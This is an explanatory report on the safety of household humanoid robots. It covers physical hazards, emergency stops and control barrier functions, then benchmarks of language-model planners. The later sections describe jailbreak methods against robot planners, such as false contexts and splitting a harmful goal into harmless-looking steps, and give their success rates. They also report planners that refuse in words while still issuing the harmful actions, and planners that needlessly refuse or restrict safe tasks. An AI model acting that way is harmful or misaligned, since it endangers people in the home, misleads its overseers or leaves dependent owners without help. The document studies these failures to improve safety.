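HIC also applies only to the head. It does not measure broken ribs, cuts, burns or eye injuries, nor does it measure the rotation of the head, which can injure the brain. If a child's head is resting on the floor when the robot lands on it, the head can hardly accelerate, so HIC can stay low while the weight crushes the skull.

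### Trapped fingers, dropped pans and knives

1X says NEO's covered joints make its surface "entirely pinch proof". That prevents fingers from getting caught in the robot's elbow, but not in pinch points elsewhere in the house. A robot can still trap a child's fingers by closing a drawer.

1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes fingers that yield when pushed, such as by a closing drawer. A fingertip can also push with up to 45 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4.6 kg object. That force would be unpleasant on an adult's forearm but could be fatal on a baby's throat. Clamping also hurts at a lower force than a brief knock does, and it continues until something lets go. A robot that freezes when something goes wrong may therefore keep a person trapped.

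An object the robot drops can hit someone with as much energy as the moving robot itself. A 2 kg cast-iron pan that falls 1.2 metres lands with 24 J, nearly as much as NEO's kinetic energy when walking. A 25 kg load, the most NEO can carry, lands with 196 J after falling 0.8 metres.

Wear makes drops more likely. 1X rates NEO's tendon drives, in which motors pull on cables, for 2 million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. At one cycle every four seconds for four hours a day, a drive would reach 2 million in about 18 months. 1X promises a replacement within a day, but if the cable fails while the robot is holding a pan, the replacement comes too late to prevent the drop.

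A force limit offers little protection against heat or sharp edges. 1X lists pouring tea from a kettle among the abilities of its new hands, and a spill of freshly boiled water can badly scald a child however slowly the robot moves.

A knife concentrates the force of a robot's hand on a much smaller area. A 20-newton push from an open palm of 50 square centimetres produces a pressure of 4 kilopascals, which is harmless. The same push through a knife point of a tenth of a square millimetre produces 200 megapascals, or 50,000 times as much. A force cap that suits an empty hand is therefore almost no guide to whether the hand is safe once it picks up a knife.

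### The battery

NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours, or about 3 million joules, nearly 15,000 times the energy of the robot's fall. The robot normally uses that energy over four hours. In a battery fire, one overheating cell can cause neighbouring cells to overheat, and the burning materials release toxic gas and additional energy.

The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) says some standards treat 1 kilowatt-hour as the threshold for a large battery, typically one for commercial or industrial use, and warns that a humanoid's pack may exceed this many times over. NEO's pack doesn't, which is another benefit of its light body.

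Exponent's best evidence comes from e-bikes and scooters, which spread through homes before they were adequately regulated. Some models had protections that seemed sound in the design but failed to stop a fire in one cell from spreading through the pack. Water also got into batteries, which many manufacturers had not anticipated. A home robot will encounter spills, and it can fall down a step. NEO's hands are submersible, but 1X rates its body only as splash-proof.

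Charging also needs attention, because NEO plugs itself in and may well do so while the family sleeps. 1X promises an hour of running time for every six minutes of quick charging. Since the 842 watt-hour battery runs the robot for four hours, quick charging would take about 2.1 kilowatts, more than the 1.8 kilowatts an ordinary 15-amp American socket can supply. The charger must therefore either store energy or use a bigger supply. According to Exponent, regulators have yet to decide what a high-energy home robot needs beyond a standard outlet.

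In May 2026, a humanoid called Stewie reportedly flew from Las Vegas to Dallas in a passenger seat its owner had bought. Days later, Southwest barred humanoid robots from the cabin and checked baggage because of their lithium-ion batteries, according to IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026).

### Injuries and allegations so far

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone. This is only mildly reassuring, because few humanoids do useful work, fewer do it near the public, and companies know only about accidents reported to them.

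Lim (2026) reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that a Unitree G1 performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach when he leaned in close. The boy crouched in pain but reportedly escaped serious injury. Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons and cites experts who said this could damage a small child's organs. That figure can't be a measurement of this kick, since the boy wasn't wearing a sensor.

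Lim also reports that in March a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi swung its arm and injured a child, and that at a robot sports event a machine left its track and hit a spectator.

Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". That is believable, since the robot was performing a spinning kick from its programme and a child was in the way. The G1 weighs about 35 kg, close to NEO's weight, so a light robot can hurt a child without any fault in its motors.

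In August, another Chinese robot ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks, according to *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026). Both the fall and the sparks would have endangered a person standing behind it.

The most serious allegations concern Figure. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, saying it had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), the complaint describes a warning to executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door.

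A blog post on the case, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, lists further claims from the complaint:

- In impact tests, the Figure 02 produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold.
- The robot that hit the refrigerator narrowly missed an employee, and another came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.
- Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic".
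- Employees worked close to robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency stops.

The complaint also alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording accidents and near misses, according to a law firm's summary, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). If a maker has no such system, its statement that it knows of no serious injuries is weaker evidence that none have occurred.

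Figure denies the allegations. According to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), a spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would refute the claims in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a good review weeks earlier. He had also publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in June 2025, about two months before he lost his job, though an employee's public praise may not reflect what they believe.

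These accounts date from the first weeks of the lawsuit and mention no ruling or settlement, so they report allegations rather than findings. DDG explains that California law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, though the employer can rebut the presumption. A verdict for either Gruendel or Figure might therefore not settle how badly the robot can injure someone's skull. The tests also involved the Figure 02, whereas the company designed the lighter, softer Figure 03 for homes. Figure could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing impact tests of the new robot.

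### Why cutting the power can make things worse

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory arm cuts power to its motors, and brakes hold the joints in place. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safe without power.

A biped needs power to stay standing. If its motors lose power, it collapses, and if brakes lock its joints mid-step, it topples. A full-size biped that loses power "can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Journal.

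A stiff 168 cm robot that is leaning five degrees when its joints lock takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. An 85-year-old in an armchair can't get out of the way in that time, but a controller that still has power can act to make the fall less dangerous.

The robot should therefore reach a stable posture before its power goes off. Sitting or kneeling works if the robot can hold the posture without power. Even a partial crouch reduces the energy of a fall. If a 30 kg robot lowers its centre of mass by 0.4 m under control and then falls the remaining 0.3 m, the fall releases 88 J instead of 206 J. For a 90 kg robot, the energy drops from 618 J to 265 J.

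Kneeling takes time, working leg motors and a clear patch of floor. On a staircase there may be nowhere to kneel, and a robot carrying a pan of hot water has to avoid spilling it. If a toddler caused the stop, the robot also has to avoid kneeling on the child.

If the robot can't avoid falling, a controlled fall can still reduce the damage. The robot can bend its knees, turn so that a padded part lands first, and fall away from people. To fall away from people, the balance controller needs their positions. A controller such as Figure's System 0 gets no camera images, so engineers would have to send it those positions quickly and reliably. A controlled fall also needs electricity, so a robot that might lose its main battery in mid-step should have a small reserve that can power a few seconds of kneeling.

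A heavy wheeled base avoids much of this problem. With its brakes on and its weight low down, the robot can lose power and stay upright, unless it was reaching too far with something heavy. It can't climb stairs, but that seems a very good compromise for a family in a flat.

### Protections that ignore what anyone says

Some protections work whatever the language model decides, because they are built into the robot's materials and motors or into separate controllers that the planner cannot change. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety, and that recent work favours bodies that give way on contact, sensors that help avoid collisions, and controllers that can cope with faults and falls.

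NEO's body is the clearest commercial example. A lattice of soft polymer covers its hardware, spreading the force of a collision and making the contact last longer. The motors matter as well. Most robot joints use gears to turn a small, fast motor into a strong, slow joint. 1X points out that high gearing multiplies inertia and friction along with torque. For inertia, the relation is

inertia felt at the joint = N² × inertia of the motor

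where N is the gear ratio. With a ratio of 100:1, someone who pushes on the joint has to move the equivalent of 10,000 times the motor's inertia. With 10:1, it is 100 times. 1X gives ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for NEO's hands, compared with the 100:1 and 200:1 it says are common elsewhere. Low gearing needs a stronger motor for the same torque, and a stronger motor usually has more inertia of its own, so the real advantage is smaller than these numbers suggest. It is still large. A finger that yields when a child pulls on it also keeps working this way when every computer in the robot has crashed.

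Designers can also cap the robot's speed and force. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a hand limited to 0.5 m/s carries 1/256 of the energy it has at NEO's listed maximum of 8 m/s. But a robot may need to move its arms and legs fast to catch its balance, and a strict speed cap could turn a stumble into a fall. A force cap can also interfere with the robot's work. Holding up NEO's listed arm payload of 18 pounds (8 kg) takes about 80 newtons, and the robot has to tell that load apart from a person it is pushing against.

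A limit such as a maximum speed protects against a bad plan only if the planner can't override it, for example to finish a chore sooner. The same is true of the "no go" zones that 1X promises as a privacy feature, according to *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025). A separate controller that stops the robot from entering the nursery is a real barrier, but if the zone is only an instruction in the language model's prompt, a visitor could persuade the model to ignore it.

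A safety-rated stop is a protective function that engineers have built and tested to a stated failure rate. If the stop fails dangerously once in a million hours, 10,000 robots each running four hours a day would have one dangerous failure every 25 days on average. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because the stop has to fail at the moment someone needs it. This estimate is impossible without a stated failure rate. The safety part of 1X's specification lists the soft body, the covered joints, HIC and the tendon drives, but no emergency stop.

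The location of the button matters too. A person lying under the robot can't reach one on its back.

### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed cap is too strict in an empty room and too loose next to a baby. A control barrier function adjusts the limit to the situation. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe. The controller then accepts only commands that satisfy

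dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under the command and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, it may only shrink slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the robot starts out safe and every command satisfies the inequality, h never becomes negative.

Take a robot moving straight towards a person who is standing still. Let d be the distance between them in metres, and suppose the robot should stay at least half a metre away, so h = d − 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed v, h shrinks at that speed and dh/dt = −v. The inequality becomes v ≤ α × (d − 0.5). With α set to 2 per second, it gives these limits:

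| Distance to the person | h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.7 | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 m/s |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 | Must back away at 0.2 m/s or more |

If the planner commands a speed of 1.4 m/s at a distance of 0.8 metres, the controller lowers it to 0.6 m/s, the highest speed allowed at that distance. The wording of a request cannot change this limit, because the controller receives only a speed and a distance.

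The guarantee depends on accurate measurements and on how quickly the robot can change speed. If the cameras measure a person's distance as 0.8 metres when it is really 0.6, the robot may approach at 0.6 m/s when the correct limit is 0.2 m/s. The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which no 30 kg machine can do, so a real controller has to start braking earlier.

People also move. If a toddler runs at the robot at 1 m/s from 0.8 metres away, the robot has to back away at 0.4 m/s, and if there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the inequality. Koetsier argues that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a bad decision. That is often true, but the robot may have done nothing wrong before the child came round the corner.

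The half-metre rule would also stop the robot from handing anyone an object. For handovers, engineers have to replace it with a rule that allows contact at low speed and low force.

### A bottle of bleach

None of the limits on speed, force and head acceleration stops a robot from handing a bottle of bleach to a three-year-old. A full one-litre bottle weighs about 1.1 kg, so holding it out at 0.3 m/s gives it about 0.05 joules of kinetic energy. The arm supports about 11 newtons, the padded fingers let go as soon as the child pulls, and the robot keeps its balance throughout, so nothing triggers the emergency stop.

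Force caps and soft bodies still work when the language model has been jailbroken, because they don't depend on what instructions or objects mean. For the same reason, they can't stop the robot from handing a child bleach instead of apple juice. An engineer could write a barrier function that keeps bleach at least two metres from any child, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the software that recognises the bottle and the child. The engineer would also need rules for dishwasher tablets, button batteries, medicines and everything else in the house that can poison or choke a child without being heavy, fast or hot.

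## Unsafe actions from ordinary requests

A soft body and a force limit won't stop the robot from handing a child bleach, so the planner has to. Even when nobody is trying to trick it, the planner can fail in three ways. It can obey a plainly harmful request, such as a four-year-old's order to put the kitten in the tumble dryer. It can miss a hazard that is already in the room, for example by having the robot microwave soup in a metal bowl. Or it can create a hazard during a harmless chore, for example by having the robot light the stove and then leave to water the plants.

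### Obeying a plainly harmful request

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) contains 750 tasks in a simulated house. The core is 600 detailed instructions, 300 hazardous and 300 safe, of about the same length. The hazards fall into ten categories, five of harm to people and five of harm to property. A typical hazardous instruction is to break a vase.

In one study, nine planner designs ran on GPT-4 with prompts that did not mention safety. The most cautious design refused 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions, and most designs refused none. One design's plans would have achieved the harmful goal 69% of the time. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these results are dated.

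The method is still useful, because it separates caution from incompetence. A planner that fails to break the vase may have held back or may simply have failed to find the vase. Yin and colleagues write the success rate on hazardous tasks that a planner doesn't refuse as

P(success on a hazardous task) = θ × (1 − α)

where θ is the planner's success rate on safe tasks it accepts and α is the chance that it detects the danger and avoids it. If a planner completes 70% of safe tasks and 42% of hazardous ones, α is 40%. The formula assumes that both sets are equally difficult and that skill and caution are independent. For all nine designs, bad planning prevented more harm than caution did. That kind of protection disappears as robots get better at housework.

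Refusal rates also depended on wording. Another 100 tasks described the same danger at four levels of abstraction, ranging from concrete actions, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on, to "causing harm to property". The most cautious design refused 19% of the most concrete versions and 48% of the most abstract. People rarely name the type of harm when they ask for something, so a household robot will mostly receive concrete requests.

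Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested several leading language models of the time on robot tasks, including home assistance. Every model failed the tests. The models accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. They also produced discriminatory outputs, such as labelling "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, untrustworthy. The study examined only the models' answers, not robots' actions. Still, an ordinary tidying request such as "put the crutches in the garage" could leave someone who needs them stranded.

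Current models are far better at refusing. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tests models on 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces and public places. In 1,092 tasks the model gets a single image, and in the other 540 it gets a sequence of two to eight images showing a task in progress. It can proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. In the sequences it can also fix a failure itself or call a person. An answer counts as fully correct only if the type of response, the explanation of the risk and the proposed action all pass.

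| Model | Fully correct, single image | Fully correct, sequence | Harmful goals accepted, sequence | Safe tasks restricted, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 26.9% | 5.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 20.8% | 7.6% | 78.5% | 10.5% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |

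Claude accepted no harmful goals, but a goal counts as accepted only if the model chooses to proceed without conditions. Claude did not refuse in 20.3% of the harmful sequences. Asking a question or calling a person may be safe in these cases, but carrying out a harmful request with precautions is not.

The bottom two rows are more worrying for homes because both models are small and one of them, RoboBrain, was developed for robots. Model size hardly affected task completion in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but judging by this table, it matters a great deal for recognising which tasks the robot shouldn't start.

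### Missing a hazard in the room

A robot asked to microwave soup in a metal bowl should move the soup to a china bowl and heat it there rather than refuse. Planners therefore need to detect the metal, identify the hazard and choose a remedy.

Google DeepMind studies this problem as semantic safety, meaning whether an action is sensible given what the objects and people are. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced its first ASIMOV benchmark together with written rules for robots, called constitutions. In the benchmark, a model receives a situation and an instruction and judges whether following the instruction is desirable. Researchers then compare its judgements with people's, with and without a constitution in the prompt.

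The name comes from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. That law covers the metal bowl in principle, but it doesn't help if the model fails to detect that the bowl is metal. A rule against metal in microwaves is much easier to apply, but the household then needs separate rules for eggs, sealed jars, and other hazards. The paper studies this trade-off between specific and universal rules. Putting either kind of rule in a prompt can influence the model's output but doesn't restrict what the motors can do.

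Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, replaced the first benchmark with ASIMOV-2.0, drawing on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. It has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios ask which injury is likely, how severe it would be and how a proposed action would change the risk.
- 287 generated videos, each 5 to 10 seconds long, show a situation becoming dangerous, and ask for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury.
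- 164 images come with a rule about the robot's own body, such as a 10 kg limit per arm, and ask the model to point to the objects it may handle.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the best models of September 2025, identified the likely injury in the written risks 92.3% of the time on average. On video, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude. In the third part, models broke the stated rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Those models are more than a year old, so the gap between text and video is more informative than the exact scores.

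The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to Parada, it tests whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. ASIMOV-Agentic tests the right abilities because they include how a planner responds to a danger as well as whether it can identify one.

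In EmbodiSafety sequences where the robot should proceed with precautions, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response 69.1% of the time. When it did, it explained the risk correctly in 92.9% of cases, and when it got both right, its handling of the risk passed in 79.8%. Multiplying these rates gives an overall pass rate of 51%. The same calculation gives 48% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for the older GPT-5.5, so a newer model doesn't necessarily take better precautions. The marking was fairly generous, since a response needed to include only half of the expected precautions to pass.

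Cui and colleagues used generated images because many of the hazards are too dangerous to stage, and they used another language model to grade the explanations and actions. Its grades matched those of human experts on about 93% of a sample. Neither the generated images nor the automated grading can easily explain scores near 50%.

### Creating a hazard midway

A robot can create a hazard while carrying out a harmless request, even in a kitchen that was safe at the start. In an example from *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025), a robot asked to "cook some food" completes the task but leaves a fire hazard. A test that checks only whether the food was cooked would count this as a success.

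SafeAgentBench includes 50 long tasks of this kind. In one, the robot has to cook a potato on the stove and then water a houseplant, and the instructions explicitly require it to turn off the burner within two steps of turning it on. The best GPT-4 planner, which had a dedicated memory module, finished 70% of the tasks safely and 11% unsafely, and left the rest incomplete. Yin and colleagues also combined parts of several designs, giving one planner a better list of skills, a description of the scene and a reasoning step. Safe completions rose from 50% to 84%, but refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

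Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRelBench*, test the order of actions more strictly. Suppose a glass stands on a tray and the robot has to put the tray away. Moving the tray is safe only after the glass is off it. Each safety condition g has a risky action R(g), and the rule is

if aₖ = R(g), then g must be true in state sₖ₋₁

where aₖ is the robot's k-th action and sₖ₋₁ is the state of the room just before it. Removing the broken glass afterwards doesn't count.

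The benchmark has 248 tasks in which one object supports, contains or is dangerously close to another, plus 259 comparison tasks without those relations. Seven models controlled a simulated robot one step at a time, and their prompt told them to put special emphasis on safety. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of the tasks with spatial risks but only 40% safely, so it did something unsafe in almost half of the tasks it completed. It completed 93% of the comparison tasks, 65% safely. The open model Qwen2.5-72B's rate of safe completion dropped from 91% on the comparison tasks to 33% on the tasks with spatial risks.

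Adding specific safety tips to the prompt helped some models but not others, and sometimes the robot then failed to finish the chore. Tips like "keep liquids away from electronics" are hard to follow partly because the planner has to turn them into an extra step at the right point. The comparison tasks had hazards of their own, so the difference in scores is an imperfect measure of the effect of spatial relations.

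A planner that notices its mistake must still decide how to respond. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that halting is a poor response when a hazard develops during a chore, because the robot needs to remove the hazard and finish the job. For example, a robot that stops beside a lit stove leaves it on. In EmbodiSafety, Claude Opus 5.5 called for human help in 22.2% of the failures it could have fixed itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made the opposite mistake, trying to fix 84.9% of the failures that required human help.

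### Why good answers don't guarantee safe plans

Language models are trained on plenty of text about metal in microwaves, and nearly all of them will answer correctly if asked whether a metal bowl can go in one. But that question names the two objects that matter. A robot asked for soup gets an image containing perhaps a hundred objects and has to recognize on its own that the bowl is metal and shouldn't go in the microwave.

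The planner may lack information about the scene. When Cui and colleagues removed the images from the single-image tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of fully correct decisions fell from 50.3% to 32.3%. When they left only the latest image of each sequence, its score fell from 57.4% to 43.1%. The latest image may show a pan without showing that the robot heated it five minutes ago. The planner also can't protect people the robot hasn't detected, and Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which robots' person detectors more often missed children, women and people with darker skin.

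Models are worse at predicting what an action will do than at naming a risk. In ASIMOV-2.0's written scenarios, top models scored 92.3% when naming the original risk, but 74% when judging how an action would affect it and 66% when judging how severe the likely injury would be after the action. Planning consists largely of such predictions. Checking the text of a request doesn't replace them, because an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, as *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

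A room can change while the model is choosing its next action. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had eight models steer a robot through simulated streets. On the hardest trips, the robot reached its destination without a collision, hazard or traffic violation 19.8% of the time when the simulation paused for each decision, but only 0.7% of the time when pedestrians and vehicles kept moving. About 84% of the collisions with the simulation running continuously happened before the robot had received its next action. Asking the models to reason for longer raised collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip. These rates don't carry over to homes, which are less crowded than those streets, and where a humanoid would have a fast controller to react in the meantime. But the delay still makes longer reasoning, the usual remedy, less effective.

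Finally, some requests have no correct answer until the planner knows who is speaking. More knowledge about chemistry or kitchens won't help with these.

### One request for medicine

Suppose a man recovering from surgery has strong opioid painkillers in a bathroom cabinet. The robot hears, "Bring me the painkillers from the bathroom."

| Who is asking | What the robot would need to know | Sensible response |
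|---|---|---|
| The man, when a dose is due | His identity, his prescription and the time of his last dose | Bring one dose |
| The man, an hour after a dose | That he has already taken it | Tell him so, and offer to call someone if he is in pain |
| His carer, on his behalf | That the man has authorised her | Bring one dose |
| His 12-year-old grandson | That the speaker is a child and the tablets aren't his | Refuse, and tell an adult |

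The words, the cabinet and the arm movements are the same in all four rows, so a test that supplies only the sentence gives no basis for marking "bring them" right or wrong. Adding a camera image of the cabinet isn't enough, because it doesn't show who is speaking or when the man took his last dose.

When someone tells a robot to fetch pills, the robot can ask who they are for. This helps if an honest person left out a detail, but it doesn't help much with a 12-year-old who has worked out which answer will get the pills. It also doesn't protect a toddler who finds the pills after the robot has delivered them to the right person.

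Speaker identification will sometimes be wrong, and the manufacturer has to decide which errors to accept. Suppose that in each of 10,000 homes, the patient makes this request twice a day and a child or other unauthorised person makes it ten times a year. If identification is wrong 1% of the time in both directions, the robots would wrongly refuse patients 73,000 times a year and deliver opioids to the wrong person 1,000 times. A stricter setting might cut wrong acceptances to 0.1% but raise wrong refusals to 5%, resulting in 100 wrong deliveries and 365,000 wrong refusals a year, or about 36 refusals for each patient.

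These error rates are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off that a better planner can't remove. A locked dispenser that releases one scheduled dose and opens only for the patient would help more. The robot could then carry the dispenser to anyone who asked, and a mistake about who was speaking would rarely matter. For the most dangerous items in a house, changing the object is probably better than relying on the robot's judgement.

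### The cost of refusing too much

A robot that refuses every request will never give anyone the wrong pills, but it is useless. When a robot needlessly refuses a request, an able-bodied owner can fetch the item themselves, but someone who can't walk to the bathroom or lift a pan may miss a dose of medication or a meal. A refusal meant to prevent an accident can also cause one, if an unsteady person climbs on a chair to reach what the robot wouldn't bring.

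On EmbodiSafety, the leading closed models needlessly restricted between 26.3% and 75.4% of safe tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 49.2% with single images and 42.1% with sequences. "Restricted" covers any response except proceeding, including refusals and unnecessary questions or precautions. The test tasks also involve far more danger than ordinary home life, so the rate in a home may be lower. But if a robot received 20 safe requests a day and restricted a fifth of them, its owner would still face four needless obstacles daily.

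Training can easily make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, and both stopped accepting harmful goals in the sequences. But the larger model then restricted 71.9% of safe sequences, up from 47.4%, and called a person for 55.6% of the failures it could have fixed, up from 7.1%. If a company advertised only the first result, its robot would look very safe but would keep interrupting its owner. False alarms from separate guardrails would add to the interruptions.

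The benchmark counts every needless restriction equally, whether the robot delayed someone's biscuit or their insulin. A more useful measure would record what the person lost and whether they had another way to get it. Testers would need to include disabled people, who will use the robot for different things and have fewer alternatives when it refuses.

Some owners will also face more refusals than others. People whose speech is hard to recognise may fail the identity check more often. If a planner treats mute people as less trustworthy, as models did in Azeem and colleagues' tests, a cautious policy will most affect people who type their requests because they can't speak.

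Adults are also entitled to take risks. A wheelchair user who asks for a sharp knife usually wants to chop onions, and a robot shouldn't overrule a smoker who asks for a lighter. The case for refusing is much stronger when the request endangers someone else, such as a child in the same kitchen. A planner that treats both situations alike will either endanger the child or take away the owner's independence. If it refuses in both, the owner will also have a good reason to look for wordings that get past it, which anyone else in the house can then use.

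## Jailbreaking the planner

A smoker who keeps rewording a request until the robot fetches the lighter has jailbroken the planner, though harmlessly. Someone who wants the robot to film a housemate in the bath or knock them down the stairs can also keep looking for a wording that works. Since 2024, several research groups have shown that such attempts often succeed against the language models that control robots.

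### Why refusals transfer poorly to actions

Developers designed refusal training for chatbots, whose output is text. A model can learn to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent from the words alone, because they are dangerous wherever they appear. A robot's output is movement, and the same movement can be harmless or deadly depending on what is nearby. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to move forward, which is safe in an open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. In a house, "put it down here" is a safe instruction to a robot holding a kettle over a worktop, but a dangerous one if the kettle is over a cot.

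A plan can be dangerous even when its wording is harmless. "Pick up the bottle, take it to the playroom, put it on the low shelf" sounds like tidying up, but it could endanger a child if the bottle contains drain cleaner. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that individually safe actions can be unsafe in combination, so a model that judges each step separately may approve them all and still cause an injury. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a planner refused openly harmful requests far more often than requests for the same outcome broken into harmless-looking steps.

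A planner can also refuse a request in its reply while still issuing the commands to carry it out. Many planners output both a reply to the speaker and a list of skill calls for the software that moves the robot. Suppose someone asks the robot to put the lodger's phone in the bath. The robot may apologise and explain that it can't damage other people's property, while the list contains "pick up the phone, go to the bath, let go." Because the software uses only the list, the robot still drops the phone in the bath.

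Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, documented this behaviour in GPT-3.5. They attribute it partly to training data in which examples of safe behaviour consist mostly of ordinary language, with much less code, so the model learns to refuse in sentences but not in function calls. Their definition of a safe system covers both outputs. It requires that

S_L(i) × S_A(i) = 1 for every input i

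where S_L is 1 if the words are safe and 0 if they aren't, and S_A is the same for the actions. An apology with harmful steps attached scores 1 × 0 = 0. A tester who reads only the apology would count it as a correct refusal.

With a written list, the tester can at least compare the two outputs. Helix 02 produces no such list, so the tester has to watch what the robot does.

### Three weaknesses and how often they worked

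Zhang and colleagues built their tests around three weaknesses. They describe 277 harmful requests, although Li and colleagues report 230 in their survey. The requests fall into seven categories, including physical harm, privacy violations, fraud and sabotage. The table shows the share of requests that led the planner to output a harmful action.

| Weakness | Words | Actions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
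|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false context gets the model to drop its restrictions | Unsafe | Unsafe | 83% | 45% |
| The model declines in words but outputs the steps | Safe | Unsafe | 66% | 54% |
| The model misses the harmful result of a mild-sounding request | Safe | Unsafe | 65% | 49% |
| None (plain harmful request) | | | 25% | 24% |

GPT-4o, the newer model, resisted false contexts much better. Zhang and colleagues say that companies frequently patch their models against this kind of trick. GPT-4o improved less on the other two weaknesses, and the gap between words and actions became the easiest of the three to exploit. A company that trains its model on known chatbot jailbreaks may therefore leave the problems specific to robots largely unsolved.

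Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 Turbo complied with 79% of requests for sabotage, such as damaging someone's belongings, but only 3% of requests to violate someone's privacy. Adding a false context to the privacy requests raised that figure to 82%.

These percentages may overstate what a robot could have done. The planner's list of functions included a catch-all for tasks that none of its real skills covered, so it could output a "harmful action" that the robot could not perform. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested a physical system with robot arms, a microphone and GPT-4 Turbo as its planner. They tried each of three attacks on 35 requests. On average, the arm carried out the harmful request in 24 of 35 cases (69%), compared with 8 of 35 (23%) when they asked without using an attack. The same three attacks averaged 71% without a robot, so they worked almost as well on real hardware. But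 the arms were fixed to a table, with everything they needed in front of them. A home humanoid would often have to find the object first and carry it to another room.

### Why many chatbot jailbreaks fail on robots

People have shared chatbot jailbreaks on web forums for years, but most of them work badly on robots. Zhang and colleagues collected 100, sorted them into five types and tried them on their GPT-4 Turbo planner. Success rates for the five types ranged from 1% to 14%, compared with 25% for harmful requests without a jailbreak.

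This happened because the developer's instructions had already given the model a role, as a robot with a particular body and set of functions. A typical chatbot jailbreak assigns a different role. When the model adopted the new role, it tended to abandon the old one and produce text that the robot's software couldn't use.

A jailbreak of a chatbot succeeds as soon as the forbidden text appears. On a robot, the output must also be something the robot can carry out with its skills and in its surroundings. If a jailbroken planner produces an essay on burglary, the output breaks its developer's rules but doesn't move the robot. A plan fails if it calls a nonexistent skill or sends the robot to a shed behind a locked door. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues also note that two innocent wordings of one request can make a robot behave differently, so an attacker's request may fail for reasons unrelated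 to safety.

*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that a jailbreak's physical consequences depend on whether the resulting plan can run. In *POEX* (2024), Lu, Huang and colleagues designed an attack to produce harmful plans that can run. They report an average acceptance rate of 70% and an execution success rate of 60% on 150 harmful tasks.

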